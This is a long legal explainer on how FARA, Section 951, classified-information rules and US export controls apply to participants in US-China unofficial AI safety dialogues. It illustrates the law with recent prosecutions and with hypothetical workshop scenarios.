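The FARA Unit also released advisory opinions late in 2025, answering people who had asked whether they needed to register. FARA.us reported twelve more in autumn 2026.

The department revived the proposed rule in August 2026, saying that it was considering a final version with "many, but not all" of the original proposals, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026). It expected the rule to make exemptions more widely available to corporations and law firms, which is nearly the opposite of what the Reporters Committee had feared in 2025. Whether a non-profit with a Chinese academic partner would benefit depends on the final text.

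States are also adding rules. Foley's *A New Year and a Renewed Focus on Foreign Influence Laws* describes laws in several states with disclosure requirements very similar to FARA's, so a participant who has dealt with the federal law may still need to check state law.

### The warning of September 2026

The Justice Department's warning of 16 September 2026, quoted in the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents*, covered Section 951 as well as FARA. The department said the two laws help stop foreign governments from using undisclosed agents and covert funding "to illegally influence public debate, suborn sedition, or interfere with official proceedings". The warning applied to both citizens and non-citizens. The department listed demonstrations "designed to further the propaganda or other goals of the foreign power" among the activities that can require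 registration. It also said it protects the First Amendment rights of people who express their opinions publicly.

None of this changed the law. Wiley thought the announcement might signal more enforcement after a quiet year, and advised anyone doing political or "quasi-political" work for a foreign principal to check their compliance.

Some commentators think the warning was aimed at critics of AI. The journalist Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Target AI Critics As "Foreign Agents"*, linked it to Trump's posts blaming China for opposition to data centres and concluded that the targets were ordinary Americans. The timing makes this plausible, but the department did not say so. Klippenstein also overstated the warning when he wrote that anyone whose public activity furthers a foreign power's goals must notify the government. Under the department's text, this duty applies to people who act "as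 an agent" of that power, so opposing a data centre for local reasons does not make someone a Chinese agent, even if the Chinese government welcomes the opposition.

A letter that Senator Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, sent to the acting Attorney General in June 2026 is better evidence that politicians want to use FARA in disputes over AI. Cotton asked for an investigation of "foreign influence efforts targeting the buildout of American AI infrastructure". His main example was Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai. Cotton said that Singham funds US non-profits that oppose data centres, and that the Chinese government is the "ultimate paymaster". He complained that nobody in the alleged network had faced FARA charges. Days earlier, Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked the FBI and the White House for a briefing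 on similar concerns.

Cotton's letter concerned campaigns against data centres, and Klippenstein's account of it does not mention scientific dialogues. Convenors still have reason to take it seriously, because a joint statement signed by Chinese and American participants, asking Washington to change its AI policy, would be easy to describe as foreign influence. The convenor would have to explain who asked for the statement and who paid for it.

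### The prosecution of Sue Mi Terry

The FARA case most like unofficial diplomacy concerns South Korea, an American ally. Sue Mi Terry was a CIA analyst and a White House official responsible for Korea and Japan. She left government in about 2011, then worked at several think tanks and often appeared in the media as a Korea expert. In July 2024 a grand jury charged her with failing to register under FARA and conspiring to violate it.

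The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* (2024) alleges some conduct that is routine for policy experts. According to the indictment, Terry asked a South Korean diplomat for "thoughts/material" before giving a speech. In March 2023 she texted an official a list of questions about relations with Japan, and the next day a newspaper published an article she had co-written that was "broadly consistent" with the answers. A month later her think tank co-hosted a conference with a South Korean institute, after an official had urgently asked her for help finding a room.

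Other allegations are much harder to explain as scholarship:

- In January 2019 she organised a private meeting in Washington for the head of South Korea's intelligence service. Her contact, an intelligence officer posing as a diplomat, sent the names of possible guests to Seoul for approval.
- Intelligence officers bought her a coat and two handbags worth more than $9,000 in total, as well as many expensive meals.
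- In June 2022 she was one of five experts at an off-the-record meeting with the Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. An intelligence officer picked her up afterwards in an embassy car and photographed her notes.
- The following month she invited congressional staff to drinks that the intelligence service had secretly paid for. She later told the FBI that this was like "bringing the wolf in".
- The service put about $37,000 into an account that she controlled at her think tank. When an officer suggested another embassy cheque, she advised using a third party because a large direct payment would "look suspicious".

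Prosecutors also had evidence that Terry knew about the law. Three times, she stated on a House of Representatives witness form that she was not registered under FARA. This was true, but it showed that she had heard of the register. One of those hearings took place on the day $11,000 from the intelligence service reached her programme's account. FBI agents had warned her in 2014 that South Korean intelligence might offer to pay secretly for conferences.

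Terry said she was innocent. Her lawyer, Lee Wolosky, argued that the US government was prosecuting her for the normal work of an independent scholar, and that she had often criticised the South Korean government. Her lawyers asked the court to throw out the case on free-speech grounds. The judge refused in February 2026, rejecting the argument that criminal enforcement of FARA chills protected speech (Setty, 2026, *NY Judge Rejects 1st Amendment Challenge In FARA Case*). The judge also let prosecutors use what Terry had told the FBI in interviews lasting more than six hours (Law360, *Ex-CIA Analyst Loses Bid To Bar FBI Interview In FARA Case*).

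Prosecutors still seemed to be preparing for trial in late September, when they named the three intelligence officers in a court filing. They pointed out that one of the officers had searched online for "fara act" in 2018. The trial was due to start on 27 October (Poulson, 2026, *U.S. attorneys name South Korean intelligence 'handlers' of indicted former CIA analyst*).

Two weeks before that date, the department agreed to suspend the prosecution for a year and then drop the charges if Terry met certain conditions. These restrict her travel and contact with the South Korean government, according to The Korea Times' *US to drop S. Korea intelligence case against ex-CIA analyst* (2026). She admitted no wrongdoing but accepted some of the facts, including the gifts and the notes from the Blinken meeting. ABC News' *US halts prosecution of former CIA analyst* (2026) reports no explanation in the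 court documents beyond a statement that the deal best served Terry's interests and those of the United States.

No jury or appeal court will therefore decide whether Terry's conduct was criminal, assuming she keeps to the deal. The February decision is the most recent ruling on the free-speech argument, but other judges do not have to follow it. It is also hard to tell from the case how the department interprets the Bondi memo. The department kept prosecuting for twenty months after the memo, presumably because the involvement of intelligence officers made the case look enough like espionage. It may then have agreed to the deal because it changed its mind, or because it had undisclosed doubts about winning.

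For participants in the AI talks, the conditions of Terry's deal are almost as worrying as the charges. Terry, a Korea specialist, now has limits on her contact with the South Korean government. A similar agreement about China could end a convenor's career in Track II without a conviction. Even before the deal, the Council on Foreign Relations, where Terry worked, had put her on unpaid leave after the indictment.

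The allegation about the Blinken notes should concern the workshop participants most. Suppose the State Department invites the retired official to a private discussion of China's AI policy, and the professor asks how it went. Emailing the professor a summary would repeat some of the most damaging conduct alleged in the Terry case, even if the retired official wanted only to keep the dialogue useful and had never accepted even a lunch.

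### Disclosure and free speech

FARA's defenders argue that people can judge advice better when they know who is behind it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, disclosure helps the government and the public evaluate agents' activities. The congressional staff who went for drinks with Terry's contacts would surely have wanted to know that their hosts were intelligence officers. Unlike the Logan Act, FARA does not forbid discussing a subject or taking a side. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a critic of the law that supported Terry in court, concedes in *Knight Institute and ACLU Urge Court to Construe Foreign Agent Registration Act* that the government has a legitimate interest in informing Americans about foreign influence.

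The Institute objects to the breadth of the law. It and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that a broad reading would discourage speech on public issues and let the government target people whose opinions it dislikes. They cited the civil rights leader W.E.B. Du Bois, whom the government prosecuted for distributing anti-nuclear literature from a French group. The court acquitted him, but the case badly damaged his reputation.

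The Reporters Committee adds that nobody really knows what counts as a "request", and that registering would be "poison" for journalists, whose audience must believe they are independent. Registering would harm AI researchers who advise Congress for the same reason. In theory the convenor could avoid all legal doubt by registering as an agent of the Chinese university, but American officials would then have a strong reason to ignore the convenor's advice.

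The argument for disclosure is convincing when someone has hidden a payment or the identity of a host. It is much weaker when the convenor of a public dialogue briefs Senate staff at a Chinese colleague's suggestion. If the convenor tells the staff who organised the workshop, who paid for it and who suggested the briefing, a federal filing would add little. FARA's wording doesn't distinguish these situations well, so participants have to rely on prosecutors to do so. The Bondi memo suggests they will, but any Attorney General can withdraw it.

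### Britain's registration scheme

Participants in dialogues held in London also have to consider Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began on 1 July 2025. Its basic tier requires people to register if any foreign power directs them to carry out political influence activities in Britain, such as lobbying ministers or members of Parliament. Under official guidance, a request counts as direction only if the foreign power has some control over the person or can expect compliance, so the test is stricter than FARA's "request." Foreign powers include ruling parties such as the Chinese Communist Party, but not private companies or ordinary foreign academics. The enhanced tier covers almost any activity in Britain that a listed state directs, including research, and failing to register can bring up to five years in prison instead of two. When the scheme began, the enhanced tier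 listed Russia and Iran but not China. Ministers can add countries with Parliament's approval, and if they added China, a scientist at a London workshop might have to register even nonpolitical technical work that the Chinese government had directed.

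## Charges against visiting scholars and former officials: secret agency and classified information

FARA deals mainly with political and publicity work, but Section 951 of the federal criminal code covers anything a person does in the United States under a foreign government's direction, even having dinner. In December 2026 prosecutors used Section 951 against a Chinese visitor who had allegedly met American officials while posing as a think-tank employee. Former officials who join unofficial talks face a further risk because their duty to protect classified information continues after they leave government.

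### What Section 951 covers

A person breaks Section 951 by agreeing to act in the United States under the direction or control of a foreign government or official, and then doing so without first notifying the Attorney General. The acts can be otherwise legal. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Atlanta upheld the conviction of Franklin Durán, a Venezuelan businessman, rejecting his argument that Congress had meant the law only for espionage and subversion.

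The law firm Holtzman Vogel describes Section 951 as a counterintelligence law that prosecutors often use when they suspect secret work for a foreign government. It is narrower than FARA in some ways and much broader in others:

| | FARA | Section 951 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the agent acts for | A foreign government, party, company or individual | A foreign government or official |
| Link between them | An order or request, or direction or control | An agreement to act under direction or control |
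| Activities | Mainly politics, publicity, handling money and political consulting | Any activity in the United States |
| Academic exemption | Yes, for work that is not political | No |
| Maximum prison sentence | Five years | Ten years |

Ignorance is also a weaker defence under Section 951. In a 2008 case about Cuban agents, the Atlanta court held that prosecutors do not have to prove that a defendant knew about the duty to notify. They can easily prove that nobody sent a notice. The FBI agent Fokas covered this in one sentence of a 2019 affidavit against a San Francisco tour operator accused of working as a courier for Chinese intelligence.

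American citizens can be agents too. In June 2026 prosecutors charged Thomas Weir Pauken II, a journalist and US citizen who they say worked under Chinese officials' direction for at least seven years (Magnier 2026, *US citizen and journalist charged with acting as Chinese agent*). Eileen Wang, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, agreed to plead guilty under the same section. Prosecutors said she had helped spread the Chinese government's messages (Holtzman Vogel).

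The law exempts accredited diplomats, people whom a foreign government openly acknowledges as its representatives, and people engaged in legal commercial transactions. Participants in unofficial talks can't easily use the exemption for representatives, because nobody at those talks speaks for a government. A professor who agrees to take a ministry's questions to a Track II meeting in Washington might therefore be subject to the notification requirement, even though an official from the same ministry on an announced government visit would not be.

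### How much direction makes someone an agent

The most useful ruling on "direction or control" concerns Bijan Rafiekian, a business partner of Michael Flynn, who later became President Trump's first national security adviser. In 2016 a Turkish businessman paid their firm to campaign against Fethullah Gülen, a cleric living in Pennsylvania whom Turkey wanted to put on trial. Prosecutors said the Turkish government was behind the contract.

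In *United States v. Rafiekian* (2021), a federal appeals court held that a person does not become an agent by acting in parallel with a foreign government or sharing a goal with it. The person must agree to more hands-on direction or control, though it can be weaker than an employer's control over its staff. The trial judge later ordered a new trial, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2023. The ruling binds federal courts in Virginia and Maryland, where many Washington experts live, but not those in Washington.

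Suppose the professor from the Beijing workshop comes to Washington for a follow-up seminar and argues that the United States should accept Chinese safety tests. The ministry wants this too, but a shared goal does not make the professor its agent. A prosecutor has a much stronger case if the ministry gives the professor a list of officials to see and questions to ask, and the professor agrees to follow it. Most real visits probably fall between these two. Chinese participants often brief officials when they get home, and a briefing in Beijing about a seminar the professor attended for academic reasons does not show that anyone directed the trip. It becomes harder to rule out direction if the professor briefs the same official after every trip and that official starts suggesting what to find out on the next one.

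The consular official's request for an account of the workshop is a more immediate problem for the postdoc. Writing the account would be an act inside the United States for a foreign official, and it would not matter that the information was harmless or that some of it was on the participants' websites.

The closest precedent is the case of Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese engineering student in Chicago. At the direction of a Chinese intelligence officer, Ji bought background reports on eight people from commercial websites and emailed them to China, disguised as exam questions. A jury convicted him in 2022 and the judge sentenced him to eight years, but the United States released him in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Ji had dealt secretly with intelligence officers and later lied about foreign contacts when joining the US Army. A prosecutor would have much less evidence against a postdoc who answered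 one request from a consulate, and a defence lawyer could argue that a single favour is not an agreement to work under anybody's direction.

Juries do not always accept the government's view of such contacts. In February 2025 a jury in Boston acquitted Litang Liang, whom prosecutors had accused of giving Chinese officials information about local dissidents and community groups. But by then Liang had been under indictment for almost two years. In that time, someone on a temporary visa might have lost a job and the right to stay in the country.

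### The case against Di Jin

Di Jin, a Chinese citizen, flew from Shanghai to Detroit on 8 September 2026 and told border officers she would spend 11 days with a friend in Washington. Authorities arrested her three days later. On 1 December a grand jury indicted her for acting as an unregistered foreign agent and for making false statements to federal agents.

The Justice Department's *Chinese ‘Businesswoman’ Indicted on Charges of Acting as a Foreign Agent* (2026) alleges that Jin worked for the Chinese government from about 2022. Prosecutors say she repeatedly travelled to the United States and met current or former US officials to get information at the direction of Chinese intelligence personnel. They also say she used a Beijing think tank as cover. No jury has heard these allegations, and Jin is presumed innocent. Her trial should begin in early 2027.

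According to court documents described in The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese national charged with acting as unregistered foreign agent in US*, Jin first told border officers that a think tank, which she believed had ties to the Chinese Communist Party, had asked her to gather information in Washington. She said she had reported on earlier trips through a contact who used a false name and told her to delete their messages before she entered the country. She later told the FBI that Chinese officials had made up the think-tank story, and that they helped with her business affairs in China in return for information. She also said that before her 2025 trip, intelligence agents told her to ask current and former officials she knew about US-China relations.

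*China's Intelligence Collectors at Work Inside America* (Caldwell, 2026) draws on an FBI affidavit that dates the first approach to 2012, when intelligence officers in Tianjin took an interest in Jin's connections to the aircraft maker Airbus. The affidavit also states that officers told her which Americans to approach on her last three trips. If that is accurate, prosecutors should have little trouble showing direction under the *Rafiekian* test. Her lawyers could still challenge how agents obtained her statements, or argue that she exaggerated under questioning.

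In its release, the department does not specify which of Jin's statements were false, and it does not accuse her of obtaining classified information. Any Chinese scholar visiting Washington would ask about US-China relations, and a Section 951 charge does not require the answers to be secret.

This makes the case uncomfortable for genuine visitors, but it also shows why the United States has such a law. An official who agrees to coffee with a think-tank researcher would surely speak differently to an intelligence officer. If the allegations are true, Jin denied her American contacts the chance to make that adjustment, and real researchers from Beijing will face more suspicion as a result. Her contacts would have seen only an acquaintance with a think-tank affiliation who asked about policy, because the instructions and deleted messages that would make her visits criminal were hidden from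 them.

Prosecutors' announcements about Chinese visitors also warrant some caution. In a different case, officials accused three Chinese scientists at the University of Michigan of helping a colleague smuggle biological materials, and hailed the arrests as a victory for national security. White (2026) reported in February, in *China’s government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms*, that the materials were mostly tiny worms. The US government dropped the charges after what defence lawyers described as an intervention by Beijing.

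### What an American contact would face

An American who met such a visitor in good faith would not have violated Section 951, because answering questions over lunch is not agreeing to work under Chinese direction. An American who did not know about the visitor's instructions would not be an accomplice either. The first consequence for the American would probably be a visit from the FBI.

The friend Jin named to border officers, who appears to be a retired US official, told investigators that he had not known she was coming and that he believed she might have been an "informer" for the Chinese government, The Jerusalem Post reported. The newspaper did not report any charge against him. If the case goes to trial, people who met Jin could have to testify about old conversations and hand over their emails.

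The interview itself can create a new legal risk. Lying to a federal agent about something that matters to an investigation is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the person is not under oath. For example, if the lab researcher has had several friendly dinners with a visitor like Jin and tells the FBI that they discussed only published papers, knowing this is untrue, that answer could be a crime even though the dinners were legal. Deleting messages to frustrate the investigation could be obstruction of justice.

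The risk also grows if the American starts doing work for the visitor. In 2020 Dickson Yeo, a doctoral student from Singapore, pleaded guilty under Section 951 to recruiting Americans for Chinese intelligence. Yeo used a fake consulting company to find people with government or military experience and paid some of them to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia. One worked at the State Department and wrote about a serving cabinet member. The court papers did not name the Americans, but anyone who wrote such a report could still have to explain the payment to an employer, and the work could raise questions under FARA. If the report contained classified information, not knowing the real client would be a poor defence.

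### The duties that former officials keep

People who receive a US security clearance sign a non-disclosure agreement that lasts for life unless the government releases them. If they are unsure whether something is classified, they must check with an authorised official before disclosing it. Leaked information stays classified even after a newspaper publishes it, so the retired official at the Beijing workshop could break the agreement just by confirming a press report about how US agencies used to assess Chinese models.

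Under the Espionage Act, someone who wilfully passes national defence information to a person with no right to receive it can get up to ten years in prison for each offence. When the information is only spoken, prosecutors must also prove that the speaker had reason to believe it could harm the United States or help a foreign country. This would not be hard to argue if the listener advised a Chinese ministry. The Act has no exception for good motives, even if a retired official wanted only to prevent an accident with a dangerous AI system.

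Keeping private notes can also be a crime if they contain classified information. John Bolton, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to unlawfully retaining classified information in a diary entry. He agreed to pay a $2.25 million fine, and the offence carries up to five years in prison, according to the Washington Examiner's *John Bolton pleads guilty to one count of mishandling classified information* (2026). He had originally faced 18 counts over notes he allegedly shared with his wife and daughter. The broadcaster WDBO called the case the only successful prosecution in Trump's campaign of retribution against perceived enemies. Most retired officials do not have Bolton's public profile, but anyone with old work notebooks at home has reason to check them for classified information before publicly opposing the administration's AI policy alongside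 Chinese colleagues.

People who still hold clearances must report some foreign contacts and get approval for private foreign travel. The main rule, a 2017 directive from the Director of National Intelligence, requires them to report any unofficial contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service, and continuing relationships with foreigners that involve personal bonds or obligations. It does not require them to report everyone they meet at a conference, although individual agencies can ask for more. The usual penalty for failing to report is losing the clearance.

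The workshop's retired official no longer has access to secrets and so has no continuing duty to report. A serving official at a Track 1.5 dialogue has that duty, as does a lab researcher with a clearance for government contracts. People without clearances may also have to disclose these meetings if they later apply for a sensitive government job. The standard application form has long asked about foreign conferences and contacts with foreign governments in the previous seven years, and deliberately omitting them can be a crime.

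Other laws restrict what former officials can do for foreign governments:

- For one year after leaving, senior officials may not represent a foreign government before US agencies, or help or advise it with the intention of influencing them. The retired official left five years ago, so this ban has expired.
- Former intelligence staff who held certain sensitive posts may never work for the Chinese government or advise it on national security. The ban extends to organisations that the government controls or mainly finances.
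- Retired career military officers need approval from their service and the State Department before taking paid work from a foreign government, which can include teaching at a state university.

The ban on former intelligence staff is the most serious for AI dialogues because its wording covers advice as well as employment. If the retired official had held one of the sensitive posts, a prosecutor could argue that explaining military uses of AI to a Chinese state university counts as advice on national security. The defence could reply that Congress was worried about former spies selling their skills and did not mean to stop them from speaking at seminars. Former intelligence officers should find out from their old agency whether the ban applies before accepting an invitation.

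### The case of Ashley Tellis

Ashley Tellis had the kind of career that organizers of unofficial talks look for in a participant. He was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, and had advised the State Department since 2001. He also held a top-secret clearance and worked as a contractor for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. The FBI arrested him on 11 October 2025.

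He was charged with unlawfully retaining national defense information. Investigators found more than a thousand pages with classification markings in his Virginia home, some of them in trash bags in the basement, according to the Justice Department's *Government Employee Arrested for Unlawful Retention of National Defense Information*. The department alleged that he had hidden classified papers in a briefcase and printed part of a secret file after renaming it. Its announcement did not mention China.

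The meetings with Chinese officials came from an FBI affidavit. It described four dinners in the Virginia suburbs of Washington, which American Kahani, an Indian-American magazine, listed by date:

- In September 2022 Tellis arrived with a manila envelope and did not appear to have it when he left.
- In April 2023 the diners talked about relations between Iran and China and about emerging technologies. Lyngaas, reporting for CNN, quoted the affidavit as adding "including artificial intelligence".
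- In March 2024 they discussed US relations with Pakistan.
- In September 2025 the Chinese officials gave Tellis a red gift bag.

Tellis's lawyers said the bag contained tea and that investigators had mistaken normal think-tank work for something sinister (News India Times, *Indian American scholar charged in classified-records case denies leaking to China*). The envelope is harder to explain as routine, but the affidavit did not establish what was in it. The Diplomat (2025) noted that prosecutors had not charged Tellis with spying for China and suggested they might lack the evidence.

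They did not add such a charge later. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted Tellis on 11 counts of wilfully retaining national defence information, one for each document. Some of the documents concerned Chinese nuclear capabilities. Ommcom News' *Ashley Tellis Indicted On 11 Espionage Counts In US Court* (2026) explained that the case was about keeping the documents, not passing them to anyone.

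On 16 April 2026 the judge dismissed the case because prosecutors had used the wrong part of the Espionage Act. They had charged Tellis under section 793(e), which applies to people in "unauthorised possession" of defence information. His lawyers argued that section 793(d) applied instead because the government had entrusted him with the documents, according to Telangana Today's *Indian-American expert Ashley Tellis espionage case dismissed by US judge* (2026). Under section 793(d), keeping a document becomes a crime only when the holder fails to return it on demand.

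The dismissal did not clear Tellis of taking the papers, and it allows prosecutors to charge him again. They do not appear to have done so as of early December 2026.

It is unclear how much the dinners contributed to the case. They may have led the FBI to look at Tellis, or agents may have included them in the case because they made the documents seem more dangerous. Prosecutors never treated dinner with Chinese officials as a crime in itself. A participant with no classified papers at home would not have faced the charges Tellis did, but might still have attracted the FBI's attention.

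Carnegie put Tellis on leave before any trial. To stay out of jail, he had to surrender his passport, accept electronic monitoring and limits on his internet use, and provide a $1.5 million bond secured on the family home, according to Scroll.in's *US court releases Indian-origin defence expert prior to trial in espionage case*. Prosecutors later tried again to have him detained, a move his lawyers called speculative, IANS's *Indian American expert fights renewed push for detention as judge weighs arguments* reported. The government had argued that he was still a danger partly because of the decades of defence information "in his head", Telangana Today reported. That argument could apply to almost any former official whose experience makes them worth inviting to a dialogue.

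## US export controls on technical discussion

Former officials must protect classified information, but US export rules can also restrict what a lab researcher says at a workshop in Beijing. The rules cover unclassified knowledge, such as how a chip works or why a piece of software fails. Explaining such knowledge to a foreigner can count as exporting it, even if no one crosses a border.

Much of what people say at AI safety meetings needs no licence, including a good deal they have never published. The rules are strict about a few subjects, mainly advanced chips and weapons, and about people who work for Chinese organisations on the Entity List.

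The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. The State Department runs a separate and stricter system for military technology.

### How speech becomes an export

A remark needs a licence from BIS only if it meets four conditions:

1. It contains technology or source code. "Technology" means information necessary for developing, producing, using or repairing an item, and software counts as an item.
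2. No exclusion applies. The most important exclusions are for published information and fundamental research.
3. The speaker releases the information to a foreign person, or sends or takes it out of the United States.
4. A licence requirement applies to that information, to the country or person receiving it, or to what they will do with it.

Most topics on a typical agenda fall outside the export rules' definition of technology. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules do not cover information that does not meet this definition. Participants can therefore discuss with anyone how likely an AI accident is, whether Beijing will require safety tests, or what the two governments should do. The rules also do not cover non-proprietary descriptions of a system.

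"Release" includes "oral or written exchanges" with a foreign person and any inspection that reveals technology or source code, so leaving a slide on the screen can be enough. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a refugee. A postdoc on a temporary visa is a foreign person, but a Chinese citizen with a green card is not.

A release of information to a foreign person inside the United States is called a deemed export. BIS gives demonstrations and oral briefings as examples of releases. The law treats the information as if it had gone to the country where the listener most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. An engineer born in Shanghai who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian.

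The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. At the rehearsal before the workshop, the lab researcher could have let the postdoc run a compiled test program without exporting anything, but showing the postdoc the unpublished source code was an export to China.

Information can be subject to the US Export Administration Regulations without needing a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) puts the items it considers sensitive on the Commerce Control List. Everything else within the regulations is classified as EAR99, and people can usually send it to China without a licence. Code that tests whether an AI agent can evade human control would normally be EAR99, so sharing it with Chinese participants would probably be legal.

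The argument for covering speech is that a ban on shipping blueprints would achieve little if an engineer could explain them to a visitor instead. But someone answering a question over coffee has only a few seconds to work out whether the answer needs a licence, compared with weeks for someone shipping a machine.

### The same remark in Boston, Singapore and Beijing

If the lab researcher explains an unpublished design detail of an advanced AI chip to the professor, whether that is legal depends partly on the city where they meet.

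Sharing controlled technology with a Chinese citizen in Boston is a deemed export to China. eCFR's *Regional stability*, the online text of the regulation as of June 2026, exempts deemed exports from the special licence requirements for advanced AI chips and the technology behind them. The exemption helps American chip companies employ foreign engineers, but its wording is not limited to employees. Some chip technology is still restricted. For example, telling most Chinese citizens how to make gate-all-around transistors, a recent design used in the most advanced chips, requires a licence. BIS amended the regulation in November 2026, so anyone relying on the exemption should check the current wording.

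The exemption also applies only within the United States. If the professor flies home to China with notes on the chip, that is an actual export and needs its own licence. A researcher who knew about this plan could be liable for helping.

The exemption does not apply in Beijing, because the researcher has taken the information to China. The researcher would need a licence to say the same thing to the same person there.

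Holding the talks in Singapore, which organisers sometimes choose as neutral ground, does not simplify the legal position. Taking the chip design there is an export to Singapore. Explaining it to the professor is a "deemed reexport" to China, while explaining it to a Singaporean at the same table counts as sharing it with Singapore. If the researcher knows that the information will go on to Beijing, the law treats the whole transfer as an export to China.

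Technical discussion in Singapore has also become harder for chip specialists. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought too many might end up in China. The requirement also covers related software and technology, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It excludes recipients headquartered in the United States, but that would not help a Singaporean university.

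Taking files abroad on a laptop is generally an export, even if nobody opens them. BIS does not count unclassified files as exports if they have strong end-to-end encryption and the owner does not intentionally store them in a country under a US arms embargo. This exclusion could cover an encrypted laptop in Singapore, but the researcher could not safely rely on it in Beijing because China is under a US arms embargo. Complying with US rules gives no protection under foreign law, including China's own technology export controls.

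### Published information and fundamental research

Information is "published" when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library, on an open website or in a talk at a conference that any interested person can attend. The regulations don't cover published information, with a few exceptions for encryption software and code for making guns. The lab researcher could go through a published paper line by line with anyone at the workshop, including the engineer.

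An invitation-only workshop does not count as publication. The Chatham House Rule allows participants to reuse what they hear, but the six people invited are not the public. With the employer's permission, the researcher could therefore present an unpublished finding at a public talk in Beijing without a licence, but might need one to tell the engineer about it in a private meeting.

Exempting public information makes sense because the government gains little by restricting what everyone can already read, and a law against publishing research would face a serious First Amendment challenge. But the exemption can have perverse results in AI safety. Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model give dangerous advice about pathogens. A careful person would share the details only with a few experts who can fix the problem, but under the export rules that carries more legal risk than publishing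 everything.

The exclusion covers some information before it is public. Researchers can send a manuscript to co-authors, journal reviewers or people doing fundamental research, as long as they intend to make it public if it is accepted. If the professor is a co-author of the lab researcher's next paper, the two can therefore exchange drafts of it. The exclusion does not cover a document just because it is called a draft, if the company has no plan to publish it.

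The other major exclusion is for fundamental research, which means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion covers unpublished results if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so, and it applies even in private meetings.

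The postdoc's university work would usually qualify for the fundamental research exclusion, but the lab researcher's might not, because a result becomes subject to the regulations once a company decides to keep it restricted or proprietary. A company can briefly review a paper to protect a patent without losing the exclusion, but it may lose the exclusion if it keeps a general right to block publication. Two people at the workshop could therefore describe almost identical tests, and only the one from industry would have to consider export law.

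The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. If a chip company lends the postdoc confidential design files for a project, those files remain subject to the regulations even if the postdoc publishes all the results.

A less familiar exclusion may suit AI safety dialogues better. Since 2024, BIS has excluded from the regulations some technology and software, including EAR99 information, that people release while developing a standard they intend to publish. A standard can be a set of rules or guidelines for products or processes, including procedures for checking whether a product conforms. If the workshop's purpose were to write a common, public procedure for testing AI agents, a participant could argue that unpublished details of existing tests were outside the regulations. This argument would be much weaker for a general exchange of views that might one day lead to a standard.

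### Dialogue partners on the Entity List

The US government adds foreign organisations to the Entity List when it considers them a threat to its national security or foreign policy. For many listed Chinese organisations, a licence is required for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including EAR99 items, which can usually be provided to others in China without one.

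At least two organisations on the list have taken part in international work on AI safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, helped to host the March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. BIS added it to the list a year later. Zhipu, a Chinese company that develops large language models, agreed to international safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and BIS added it in January 2025. The US government accused both of helping to modernise China's military through AI, and both objected to being listed.

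Several Chinese universities with close ties to the military are also on the list. Tsinghua University, Brookings' partner, was not on it in mid-2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports no changes to the list in the first half of 2026, but BIS had added well over a hundred organisations in 2025. An organisation that was not on the list when it was invited could therefore be on it by the time of the meeting.

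Americans can still meet people from these organisations, discuss policy or published research with them, and listen to whatever they choose to share. But Americans need a licence to give them technology or software that is subject to the regulations.

US export law doesn't restrict the engineer from describing a test that keeps failing, but it may restrict the lab researcher's answer. If the answer contains unpublished information that the engineer's company needs to make its software work, it is probably technology. It would be classified as EAR99, so the researcher could give it to the professor without a licence but would need one to give it to the engineer. A vague hint such as "check how you reset the environment" probably isn't technology, although no clear line separates a hint from an answer.

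If the professor and the engineer are at the same table, the researcher cannot tell one something without telling the other. One guest from a listed company can therefore limit what the Americans may tell everyone there. Moving the workshop to Boston would probably not help, because an employee attending for a listed company is there to bring information back to it.

In 2013 the University of Massachusetts Lowell accepted a suspended $100,000 penalty from BIS under this rule for sending an atmospheric testing device to Pakistan's space agency without a licence. The device was not sensitive (it was classified as EAR99), but the agency was on the Entity List.

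Subsidiaries may soon become a problem too. In September 2025 BIS introduced the "Affiliates Rule", under which any entity at least 50 per cent owned by listed organisations automatically faces the same restrictions. BIS suspended the rule that November during trade negotiations with China (BIS, 2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. If BIS lets the rule return, workshop organisers in spring 2027 will have to find out who owns each Chinese company on the guest list.

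### Six things the lab researcher might tell the workshop

The table assumes that the lab researcher is speaking in Beijing and that the professor's university is not on the Entity List.

| What the researcher shares | With the professor | With the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| A published evaluation result | No licence | No licence |
| An unpublished testing method | Usually no licence | Licence, unless an exclusion applies |
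| A security design for model weights | Usually no licence, except for some encryption | Licence, unless it is too general to be technology |
| A design detail of an advanced AI chip | Licence | Licence |
| Unpublished model weights | Probably no licence since 19 November 2026 | Licence |
| Technical data on a military AI system | State Department approval, which it would almost certainly refuse | The same |

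Participants can safely discuss only the parts of a result that have been published. If a paper reports that a model failed a test 40 per cent of the time and an engineer asks for the unpublished code, sharing that code is a separate release.

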